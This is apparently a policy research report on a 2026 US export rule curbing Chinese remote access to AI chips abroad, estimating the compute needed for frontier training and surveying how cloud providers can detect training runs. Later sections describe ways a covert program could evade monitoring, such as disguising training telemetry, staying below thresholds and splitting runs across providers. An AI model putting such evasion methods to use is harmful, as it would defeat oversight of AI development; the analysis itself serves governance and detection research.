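The exemption is also hard to apply. A provider can use company records to find out where a customer is headquartered, but not whether it is training a recommender or a language model. The same accelerators can do both, so a customer could switch from the exempt use to the other without changing its contract. If the rental is above the threshold, the provider would then need a licence.

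#### Five countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if the data center has no Chinese customers. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. Most of the known overseas rentals took place in the first four. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

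Morrison Foerster describe the reporting as the supplier's duty, and the reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Chips for companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt from the second requirement but not the first. A supplier can ship chips to an American cloud company in Johor for its European customers without a licence, but needs one under § 744.24 if the same data centre serves Chinese companies above the threshold.

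BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It says the consequences could include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. Foreign companies and individuals involved could be added to the Entity List.

### One provider under the rule

Suppose a Malaysian-owned provider has 2,000 H100s in Johor, all bought before November 2026. It rents 500 to the Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai robotics company and 400 to a game studio in Shenzhen. Its other customers are Malaysian and Japanese. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the robotics company has access to 7.9 million TPP and the studio to 6.3 million.

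Neither customer exceeds 12 million alone, but together they have 14.2 million. If BIS counts them together, the provider was already over the threshold when the rule took effect, and it needs a licence by 17 February unless it ends or shrinks one of the contracts. If BIS counts them separately, the provider can carry on as before. Either way, it does not matter that the robotics company signed through Singapore, because its ultimate parent is in Shanghai.

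In January the robotics company asks for 300 more H100s from the provider's unused stock. That would bring it to 800 chips and about 12.7 million TPP, which is over the threshold on either reading. The provider needs a licence before it agrees, even though the chips are already in its building. It would still need one if it placed the extra 300 in a second data center in Indonesia but ran the two sites as one system, because they would count as linked.

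The provider then orders 1,000 B200s from a server maker in Taiwan for its Japanese customers. The server maker needs a licence because Malaysia is one of the five countries. If the server maker knows that the provider is serving Chinese companies above the threshold, § 744.24 probably requires a licence too. The server maker will therefore want to know about every large customer in the building, including those that will never use the new machines.

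If the same company had built its data center in Osaka, § 744.24 would apply but the five-country requirement would not. Tencent's contract with a Japanese provider for 15,000 B200s is far above the threshold. If that service was running before 19 November and is meant to continue, the 90-day deadline applies unless the service is exempt.

### What the rule leaves open

Our provider would probably not have needed a licence if its chips had been in Ohio. Chips that stay in the United States have not been exported, and the regulations define a "transfer" as taking place within a foreign country. BIS also describes the control as one on "overseas data centers". Deals like the one ByteDance reportedly made with Oracle in 2024, for chips inside the United States, therefore appear to remain lawful. That may be deliberate, since American authorities have more power over a data center at home. But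 it means that a Chinese company can still rent a large number of restricted chips if it is willing to do so under American jurisdiction.

Chips that are already installed are a smaller gap, because the rule covers both existing services and later changes of use, but enforcement is difficult. If a service was already running, BIS threatens to block future exports to the provider. This would worry a provider that plans to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips, but would matter less to one that already has enough hardware for a contract that runs until 2029.

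Capacity below the threshold needs no licence under § 744.24. TPP measures how fast chips calculate, not how long a customer uses them, so a customer could in principle keep 700 H100s for years. It could also rent from several unconnected providers. BIS's definition of linked data centers covers sites that operate as one system, and separate companies with separate networks don't fit it well. How useful such scattered capacity would be for a frontier model is a technical question.

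The rule doesn't cover chips outside US jurisdiction, but there are fewer of these than one might expect. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to many chips made abroad with American technology, and Morrison Foerster note that BIS has kept its worldwide scope for advanced computing. In May 2025 BIS also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US rules, because they had probably been made using American technology without the necessary licence. The November rule makes it harder for chip factories to treat an advanced chip as unrestricted if its designer is in a country that faces a licence requirement. A data center that used only chips developed without American technology would be outside BIS's jurisdiction, but there are few such chips to rent for frontier training.

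BIS has now formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including the export category for model weights. That control therefore no longer prevents a Chinese company from copying weights to China after training a model abroad, whether it trained under a licence, below the threshold or in the United States.

The rule is less clear about a provider that runs a finished model and sells only its answers. This could count as indirect access to computing power, because the provider's chips do the work for the customer and BIS wants to limit the running of advanced models as well as their training. But the customer never controls the chips, and a broad reading would raise export licensing questions about many ordinary AI subscriptions.

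### Does BIS have the authority?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) designed the rule to avoid the main objection to it, which is that BIS has power over exports and can't simply forbid a service such as renting out computing power. BIS can, however, refuse to let chips go to a data center that will provide that service. It calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing ones, which already restrict chips for companies headquartered in China. Wiley finds that the rule does not, on its face, completely overturn the 2009 position, though it makes the exception for remote computing much narrower.

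Critics can argue that the House would hardly have needed to vote on the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS the power to control rentals, if BIS already had that power. Supporters can reply that the bill would give BIS a broader power, over access itself, and that end-use controls on exports are not new.

That reply is more convincing for some parts of the rule than for others. BIS has a strong case when a supplier ships new chips, because that is an actual export. It also has a reasonable case when a provider puts old chips to a new use, since the regulations have long treated that as a transfer. Its case is weakest for rentals that began before the rule. The chips arrived lawfully and neither the customer nor the use has changed, so it is hard to identify an export or transfer for which the provider needs a licence. This may be why BIS threatens to restrict such providers'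 future purchases instead of declaring the continued service illegal.

The rule's origin is also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS still issued the rule in its own name, so the authorship may not matter legally. A court challenge also faces a more basic obstacle, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's decisions from the usual form of judicial review for federal agencies.

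A separate dispute concerns deals made before November 2026. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule contains "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centers that Chinese companies used remotely. Wiley takes the conventional view that US export controls did not previously bar data centers from providing such access.

Since 2023, suppliers have needed a licence for chips that are "for" a company headquartered in China, and the meaning of "for" could be disputed. If a Singapore provider buys 5,000 accelerators and rents them to any customer, the chips are clearly for the provider. But suppose it buys them only after a Chinese company has promised to rent them all and paid most of the price in advance. The provider owns the chips and can say it bought them for its own business, but BIS could argue that they were for the Chinese company from the beginning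 and that the supplier should have applied for a licence.

Alibaba's reported arrangement with Megaspeed looks much like the second case. If BIS adopted that argument and it held up, some of the rentals that almost everyone regarded as lawful might have involved unlicensed exports, and the chip suppliers could face penalties.

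## Whether rented capacity is enough for a frontier model

Companies that rent openly can get enough chips for a frontier model. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much computing AI developers use, reports in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that some leading developers mainly use capacity rented from other companies. Renting enough covertly is harder, because a large enough rental draws attention whatever the customer says it is for. If every frontier model needed a rental that large, a covert program would be noticed before anyone examined what it was running.

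### Chips, seconds and FLOP

The size of a training run depends on four numbers:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves over the whole run. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another.

Nvidia's headline speeds are twice too high for estimating training compute. The company lists the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillion FLOP per second) in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. That figure assumes sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip half of the numbers when they are zero, and large training runs generally can't use it. According to a footnote in an early H100 data sheet, speeds without sparsity are half those listed (Nvidia, 2024), so the H100's BF16 speed is about 989.5 teraFLOPS.

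For the B200, the hardware vendor Exxact lists 36 petaFLOPS for a board of eight chips, again with sparsity. That makes 2,250 usable teraFLOPS per chip. The data sheet for Nvidia's own eight-chip server (Nvidia, 2026) gives the same per-chip figure. It lists 36 petaFLOPS without sparsity for 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

The BIS threshold is measured in TPP, which is speed in teraFLOPS times bit length. At the same speeds, an H100 has 989.5 × 16, or about 15,800 TPP, and a B200 has 2,250 × 16, or 36,000. Switching to 8-bit numbers changes neither result, because the speed doubles as the bit length halves. A customer reaches 12 million TPP with 758 H100s or 334 B200s.

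Suppose the customer runs those 758 H100s for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds, at 40% utilisation:

758 × (9.895 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The table repeats the calculation for two of the known rentals. It assumes that INF Tech's Blackwell chips were B200s.

| Cluster | Total TPP | Equivalent in H100s | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s (the BIS threshold) | 12 million | 758 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
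| 2,300 B200s (INF Tech, Indonesia) | 83 million | about 5,200 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 15,000 B200s (Tencent, Japanese provider) | 540 million | about 34,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |

The 40% assumption is somewhat generous. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15% to 35% for the main stage of training, on a chip with slower connections than the H100. At 25%, Tencent's 15,000 chips would produce 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. But a developer that trains with 8-bit numbers, as the Chinese company MiniMax did for its M2 model, can nearly double its output. The figures in the table could be too high or too low by a factor of two or three.

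### What frontier models take

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers usually keep these numbers secret, so larger runs may exist.

Grok 4 may also be a poor guide to what a good model needs. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, testers did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and some people suspect that xAI lacked other developers' algorithmic improvements.

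On 4 December 2026 Anthropic gave a much lower figure for its own models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that set new performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes the later stages of training.

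Vladimir Nesov, another forum member, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, were probably exceptions that had used more. His working guesses, made as an outsider, were 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5.0 and 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a larger model whose training Anthropic has put off until January 2027.

| Training run | FLOP | B200s needed for 90 days | Multiple of INF Tech's cluster |
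|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 1 × 10²⁶ | 14,300 | 6 |
| Fable 5.0 (Nesov's guess) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 43,000 | 19 |
| Grok 4 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 71,000 | 31 |
| Anthropic's next large model (Nesov's guess) | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 214,000 | 93 |

Tan wrote in May 2026 that INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to fine-tune frontier models but "orders of magnitude" (factors of ten) too few to train new ones. The gap is nearly a factor of 100 for the model Anthropic has yet to train, about 30 for Grok 4, and less than 10 for most of this year's Claude models. Tan couldn't have known the Claude figure in May, and he was right that INF Tech could not have trained a leading model in three months. But a company would need only about six times as many chips to train one in that time, and Tencent has rented that many.

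INF Tech could in theory make up the difference by training for longer. At 40% utilisation, its cluster would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 18 months. By then the training methods would be 18 months old and competitors would be using newer ones, so a developer would prefer more chips for a shorter time.

Tan's distinction between fine-tuning and training a new model has also become less useful. A developer first pretrains a model to predict text, then improves it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, does not reflect reinforcement learning at all. In an example Radar Digital gives from his data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and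 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Most of that gain presumably came after pretraining.

A program that starts from another developer's published base model could therefore make some progress without a frontier-sized run of its own, though how much is hard to say. Reinforcement learning can also use a lot of computing, and it uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation for it in their main text, and even less in their appendix. At 10%, INF Tech's chips would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days.

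### Would such a rental stand out?

Tencent's rental of 15,000 B200s is small compared with the largest data centers. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle has roughly 700,000 H100 equivalents, about 20 times as much as Tencent rented. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* now names Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, as the world's largest, and estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of its capacity. If Colossus 2 is at least as big as New Carlisle, Horinger has at least 49,000 H100 equivalents. Tencent's rental would then equal up to two-thirds of the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centers.

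An overseas rental is more relevantly compared with the chips available outside the United States and China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for other countries. Epoch AI's lower estimate of the capacity in use at the end of 2025 is about 12 million H100 equivalents. If the shares were similar then, those other countries had around 2.2 million.

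A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would have occupied about 1.5% of that capacity. Fable 5.0 would have taken about 5%, by Nesov's guess, and Anthropic's next large model more than a fifth. Capacity has grown since, so the shares are lower now. The whole industry would know about a customer that rented a fifth of the market. A customer that rented one or two percent would be among a provider's biggest accounts, but other companies rent on that scale for ordinary reasons.

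### The bill

Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracks posted prices at 75 providers. In November 2026 the median price without a long-term commitment was $5.45 per chip-hour for a group of recent chips that includes the B200, and $1.60 for an older group that includes the H100. At those prices, 90 days would cost:

- $2.6 million for 758 H100s
- $27 million for 2,300 B200s
- $177 million for 15,000 B200s

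The H100 figure is the less certain of the two because prices vary widely. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists hourly rates from $1.49 to $6.98, which would put the cost of the smallest cluster between $2.4 million and $11 million. The B200's group also contains a much cheaper gaming card, so the median may be too low for B200s. Renting 15,000 chips would cost between $220 million and $460 million at the large clouds' rates of $6.88 to $14.24 an hour, which IntuitionLabs collected in September. A customer that signs for several years would normally pay less.

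At $5.45 per chip per hour, Tencent's $1.2 billion would pay for its chips for about 20 months, so the contract probably runs for at least that long. In 20 months, at 40% utilisation, the chips could perform about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than it took to train Grok 4. A long contract can therefore support one very large training run or several runs the size of a 2026 Claude model's.

Money may be less of a problem than finding the chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described looking for capacity in early 2026 as "like trying to book airplane tickets on the last flight out". In such a market, a customer can't quietly rent thousands of connected B200s at short notice. It has to negotiate in advance with the few providers that have them, or pay for new ones.

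### Everything besides the final run

The training run that produces a released model is only a small part of what a developer spends on computing for research and development. Before it, researchers test methods at smaller scales, generate synthetic data and train models that are never used. Denain and Wu found that final runs made up 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

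If a covert program needed the same proportions, a program with a $177 million final run would cost between $780 million and $1.8 billion in total. This estimate is rough at best, because the percentages measure spending rather than FLOP, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run does. The percentages also include research for later models, which a program that wants only one model could skip.

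Renting 15,000 B200s for six months at $5.45 an hour each would cost about $360 million, far less than leading developers spend on computing. Anthropic's computing cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Most of that, more than ten times the cost of the rental, went on research and development, and less than a third went on serving customers. In the third quarter alone, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). So a program could rent enough compute for a final training run like Anthropic's and still have far less than Anthropic has for the research that determines what to train.

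A follower may not need that capacity, because it can learn from published papers, rumors and the outputs of other companies' models. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing over a year, all of it in the cloud. At current prices that would rent about 3,000 B200s for a year, but MiniMax trails the leaders. Its higher share of spending on final runs fits the idea that followers get by with less experimentation. Z.ai's share doesn't fit, and Denain and Wu don't think three companies are enough to show that the idea is right.

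Experiments are at least easier to place than a final training run. They are separate jobs of many sizes, so they don't all need to share one fast network or even one building.

### Moving the data and splitting the work

Uploading the training data and downloading the trained model takes days at most. Nesov guesses that an Opus 4 model has 450 billion active parameters, the weights that the model uses for any one token (a word or piece of a word), and is trained on about 60 tokens per active parameter, or 27 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. The total is 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below Anthropic's figure of 10²⁶.

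At four bytes per token, the text would fill about 108 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second could carry in a day. If the model has eight times as many weights in total as it uses at once, as Nesov assumes, the finished file is about 7 terabytes at two bytes per weight and takes an hour and a half to copy out. A full checkpoint might be eight times larger and take half a day. Images and video are bulkier, and a petabyte of them would take more than nine days. To move data faster, a program could send hard drives by air, as the engineers from Beijing did.

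Splitting one training run between data centers is much harder. In ordinary training, all the chips combine their results after every step, and a step lasts seconds. For the model above, each exchange would involve something like 7 terabytes and take an hour and a half over the same connection. Companies that want to train this way across sites need dedicated, very high-capacity fiber between the sites.

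They can also let each site train separately and merge the results only occasionally. This greatly reduces traffic between sites, but the copies of the model diverge between merges, and combining them wastes some of the computing. The waste tends to grow with the number of sites and the time between merges. Both Epoch AI and Tan treat training over several clusters as a realistic option, but neither gives a figure for the loss, and results from small models may not carry over to frontier ones.

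A program that kept every site just under the BIS threshold would need about 43 sites to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days if splitting the work caused no loss, and 54 if it wasted a fifth. Sites that exchange data closely enough to train one model may also count as linked data centers, in which case BIS would add their capacity together. Two or three large sites would be far more practical than dozens of small ones, but each would be well over the threshold.

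Reinforcement learning is easier to split across clusters. Much of the work is running copies of the model on problems, and the copies don't need to exchange data with each other as they run. They send back their attempts and occasionally receive new weights. As developers devote more of their computing to this stage, a larger part of training can run on separate clusters.

### Better algorithms

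Better training methods reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability. Nesov thinks methods that became available in 2026 can achieve the same result with about a third of the compute. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer using the new methods could match it with 10²⁶, which would take 14,300 B200s for 90 days instead of 43,000. A second improvement of the same size would reduce the number of chips to 4,800, and a third would reduce it to 1,600, fewer than INF Tech has rented.

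The evidence for fast algorithmic progress is suggestive but incomplete. In *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement in AI to algorithms, and expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs grow little. Radar Digital cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluation group, that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. But loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, and measured capabilities have not improved correspondingly faster.

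Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, 15,000 B200s will soon be too few to train a model that competes with the best. A program trying to keep up with the leaders may need a bigger rental every year, while one meant to produce a particular ability, such as finding security flaws as well as a 2026 model can, will need a smaller one.

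A government or treaty inspectorate may worry more about who can reach a fixed level of ability. backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. Under one such proposal, Plan A, developers would publish their algorithmic advances, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another forum member concluded that covert projects are easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause in AI development could not last as long. Nesov was less alarmed. He thought the risk depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need, and that matching Fable 5.0 would still take 10²⁶ FLOP with the new methods.

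Without a treaty, secrecy between companies slows a covert program. Developers don't publish their best methods, so the program has to either obtain them some other way or rediscover them, which takes experimental computing that it is short of.

Anthropic supported 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point for California's AI safety law, SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended regulating large developers' models from 10²⁵ FLOP, according to 凤凰网. A cluster of 757 H100s, just small enough to stay below the BIS threshold, would take about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

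## What a provider can see of a customer's work

A customer that rents 14,300 B200s for 90 days, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, can't hide the size of the order from the company that fills it. It is less obvious what else the provider learns. There are four things it might know:

- the amount of computing the customer uses
- the type of work, such as training a model, running a finished one or rendering a film
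- the content, meaning the customer's code, data and model weights
- the purpose, or what the customer will do with the result

Heim and colleagues concluded in 2024 that providers could probably establish the amount and type of large AI jobs from records they mostly keep already. To learn the content, a provider would have to read the customer's files, which providers promise not to do unless the law compels them or they need to do so to maintain the cluster. No measurement reveals the purpose, because a bank and an intelligence agency that trained the same model on the same text would leave the same traces.

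A treaty inspector could enforce a limit on training runs knowing only the amount of compute used and the type of workload. An American official checking whether a model is for military intelligence would also need to know the purpose of the work.

### What each record reveals

Billing records are the best guide to how much computation a customer could have done. The provider has to know how many chips a customer has and for how long, and Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find these records very difficult or impossible to alter. Multiplying the number of chips by rental time and peak speed gives an upper limit on the computation. INF Tech's 2,300 chips, if they were B200s, could perform at most 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days with 16-bit numbers, or twice that with 8-bit ones. Its provider could therefore rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time without examining the machines.

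The provider can also guess the type of work from the order, because a customer that rents thousands of accelerators on one fast network probably plans to train a model. The contract may state a purpose, but that is only the customer's claim.

Scheduling software, which assigns machines to jobs, gives the provider more detail. One job that occupies 2,000 chips for seven weeks is probably a large training run, while 200 short jobs on the same chips are more likely to be experiments. But a customer that rents whole servers can install its own scheduler, and the provider then knows only that the servers are in use.

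Electricity use is a rough guide to how much computing a customer does, because it rises when chips are working but not in proportion to the number of calculations. It can be a better guide to the type of work, since training makes large numbers of chips work and pause together.

Accelerators also have counters for things such as how busy the cores are and how much memory is in use. Heim and colleagues expected training to keep the cores steadily busy and inference to vary more. Some counters record operations by number format, which comes close to measuring FLOP directly, but in 2024 providers rarely collected this data for individual customers.

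Network traffic also differs between training and inference. Chips training a model exchange a lot of data with one another but little with the outside world, while a service that answers users' questions constantly sends and receives data over the internet. Providers keep control of the network even on bare metal, and some charge for data that enters or leaves the cluster.

A provider that hosts the customer's storage can learn about the customer's work from the size and timing of files, even when encryption hides their contents. If a 50-terabyte file arrives every few hours, the customer is probably saving checkpoints of a very large model.

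Support requests can reveal more than any other source, though they are the least systematic. A customer whose run keeps crashing may send the provider error messages and pieces of code, or give an engineer access to the machines. A secretive customer can fix its own software but will still need the provider to replace broken hardware, which happens regularly in a cluster of thousands of chips.

The table shows what a provider would normally learn under each form of service. Some entries are inferences from who controls which software.

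| Source | Managed service | Virtual machines | Bare metal | Leased facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and billing | Amount, stated purpose | Amount, stated purpose | Amount, stated purpose | Upper limit on amount, stated purpose |
| Job scheduling | Amount and type for each job | Amount | Amount | Nothing if the customer runs the scheduler |
| Power | Amount, type | Amount, type | Amount, type | Amount, type |
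| Chip counters | Amount, type | Amount, type | Little without the customer's help | Little without the customer's help |
| Network traffic | Type, rough amount | Type, rough amount | Type, rough amount | Outside traffic at most, if the customer runs the network |
| Storage | Type, often content | Type, and content unless encrypted | Type, if the provider hosts the storage | Nothing if the customer runs the storage |
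| Support requests | Whatever the customer shares | Whatever the customer shares | Whatever the customer shares | Whatever the customer shares |

A customer that leases a whole building can avoid most of these sources. But the operator still supplies the electricity and can meter it.

### How confidential computing hides content

Companies routinely encrypt data on disks and while it crosses a network. Chips need readable numbers to calculate with, however, so data in use is normally exposed to anyone who controls the machine. Confidential computing protects it at this stage. On recent Nvidia accelerators it works roughly as follows:

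1. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine, and the server's main processor encrypts that machine's memory with a key the hypervisor doesn't have. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that the accelerator's protection can't work without this step.
2. The provider puts the accelerator into confidential mode. Nvidia gives control of this setting to the hypervisor's side of the server.
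3. The customer checks signed evidence from the hardware that the virtual machine is genuine and the accelerator is in the right mode.
4. The customer sends its code and data in encrypted form, and releases the key only to the machine it has checked.
5. The virtual machine and the accelerator encrypt the data that passes between them, and the accelerator does its calculations behind the hardware's protection.
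6. The customer collects the results in encrypted form.

The provider's administrators can then run the server but cannot read its memory. They still know the scale of the work. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a study of confidential computing on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, notes that the provider's side launches the virtual machines and assigns chips to them. On B300 servers, it also manages the network that links the chips.

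A provider should also still be able to learn about a customer's work from power draw when the chips run in confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that this mode did not change the energy draw of B200s. But Nvidia has a developer setting that enables the chip's performance counters and disables the security protections, which implies that the counters are unavailable in the fully protected mode.

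Customers can already rent this protection. Google Cloud supports confidential virtual machines with H100s, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, measured a slowdown of 1% to 3% for well-configured inference on B200s, compared with 30% to 40% for standard software. Training may slow down more, because part of the slowdown grows with the encrypted traffic between chips. The Blackwell setups in *The Serialized Bridge* have at most eight accelerators, about one server's worth, while a frontier training run would also have to protect the traffic between thousands of servers.

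The same hardware could eventually make customers' work more visible. Heim and colleagues describe how a customer might use it to prove, for example, that a training run left out a certain dataset, without showing the provider anything else. When they wrote, nobody had fully validated such proofs for commercial use.

### Recognising a training run from outside

In 2024 the evidence that providers could identify the type of work came mainly from research computing. Heim and colleagues cited software that had been trained on MIT's records of more than 3,000 accelerator jobs and could distinguish between AI workloads using ten different model designs with 95% accuracy. They were cautious about applying this result to commercial clouds, because researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and a 5% error rate is high if each error could mean reporting an innocent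 customer to a regulator. Heim and colleagues suggested that providers ask large customers to declare what they are running, check the declarations automatically, and investigate unclear cases.

*LLMPrism* (2025) reconstructs the timeline of a training run from traffic information that most companies running training platforms already copy at their network switches. Its purpose is to help these companies find out why a job is slow, since they can't look inside it. On real large-scale jobs, one minute of traffic was enough to identify every training job and how it divided its work among the chips. These customers had no reason to disguise their work, so the result is weak evidence about customers who do.

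#### Chip counters

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether standard hardware counters can reveal disguised training. They recorded nine counters once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, on nine Nvidia chips ranging from a laptop processor to the B200. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy across 1,404 runs of training, inference and unrelated work. On undisguised work, it was more than 99% accurate even for a type of chip they had left out when building it.

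They then improved the disguises and the classifier in turn over five rounds. In the last round, the people designing the disguises knew how the previous version of the classifier worked. An improved classifier, tested on disguises it had not encountered, still recognised between 43% and 87% of the disguised training.

Rahman and Tajdari also give a physical reason to expect detectors to keep an advantage. In training, a chip passes data forward through the model and then works backward to calculate how to adjust the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training needs about three times as much energy as inference on the same text. But a provider doesn't normally know how much text a customer is processing, so it can't look for this difference directly.

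The classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of non-training work as training. This would be a nuisance if a provider checked every customer, but to find frontier runs it only needs to check the few with thousands of chips. A more important limitation is that the largest machine in the experiment had only eight chips. Disguised training was easier to detect across several chips than on one, which suggests that detection might work at larger scales but doesn't show that it would.

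#### Power

Counters are useful only if their readings are genuine. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that whoever controls the software on a machine can invent readings or replay old ones. This matters less for virtual machines, where the provider controls the underlying server, than for bare metal and leased facilities. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores an alternative to counters, running test calculations on the chip and inferring from their timing how busy it is.

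Gargiulo and Kulp measured power from outside by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. When tested on models it had not been built on, their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. The step in which the chip updates the model's weights was especially easy to recognise. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. A classifier built with examples of other disguises still detected most of the disguised training.

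It is unclear whether this works on other hardware, and fitting a probe to every chip in a large cluster would be a lot of work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) examined whether a meter on the supply to a whole facility would be enough. About once a second, the chips in a large training run stop calculating to exchange their results, and power drops by around 30%, which gives the facility's electricity use a regular rhythm.

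The rhythm drifts when chips overheat or network links slow down, so a test for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it. Kimpson and colleagues used Viterbi tracking, a method from sonar that finds the most plausible path of a changing frequency through a noisy signal. When the meter took at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute samples, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

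The most effective disguise tested hid training in most of the short samples, but over a full day the method caught 87% of the runs that used the disguise. In a small training experiment, the disguise also increased the computing needed to reach a given result by 93%. At that rate, the run on 14,300 B200s would need about 27,600, and its cost at November 2026 prices would rise from about $170 million to $325 million. The extra computing would make the size of the run more conspicuous. The experiment used a model with only 30 million parameters, however, and the increase could be different for a frontier model.

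The study used simulated power data because companies keep facility-scale measurements private. In the simulation, one job accounted for 90% of the peak AI load. That fits a leased facility but not a building with dozens of customers, where a provider would have to meter each section separately. The method also detects a rhythm in power use that some other workloads share, including large batches of inference.

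None of these three experiments lists reinforcement learning among its ordinary workloads. This gap is significant because a cluster that only ran copies of a model on problems could look to a provider like a service with many users. The lack of outside traffic might be the best clue that the cluster wasn't serving users.

### What providers choose to look at

Cloud providers generally say that they don't monitor their customers' workloads, partly to protect privacy, although Tan notes that they have the technical ability. They probably mean only that they don't read customers' code or check what sort of model a customer is training. In six interviews, providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collected data on clusters and individual servers and used it to understand customers' workloads and improve their services. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have published research based on such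 data.

Providers have commercial reasons not to look more closely at a customer's work. Customers may leave if they think a provider is watching them, especially one that develops competing models, as Google does. An investigation also takes time, and the provider could lose one of its largest accounts as a result.

Research gives good reason to think that a provider could recognise a large, undisguised training run, at least if the provider controls the servers or meters the power. But someone would have to examine the measurements and find the result suspicious. Training models is one of the main reasons to rent a large cluster, so a provider would have no cause for alarm unless the customer had declared some other use or the law prohibited the run. This makes it harder to argue that renting exposes a covert program.

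The November 2026 rule gives overseas providers more reason to look at customers' work, because BIS can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. But none of the three 2026 experiments tested whether a provider could distinguish training an exempt recommender system from training a language model.

If a provider keeps its measurements, investigators can later use them to reconstruct how much a customer trained and when, even if nobody examined them at the time. A program that needs to stay secret for only six months may accept this risk more readily than one that needs to stay secret for years.

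### Work spread over several providers

Suppose a program divides a run of 10²⁶ FLOP equally among five providers. Each provider then has a customer using about 2,900 B200s to perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. All five might recognise a training run and still underestimate its size by a factor of five. A single provider with five data centers could avoid this error by adding up its own records.

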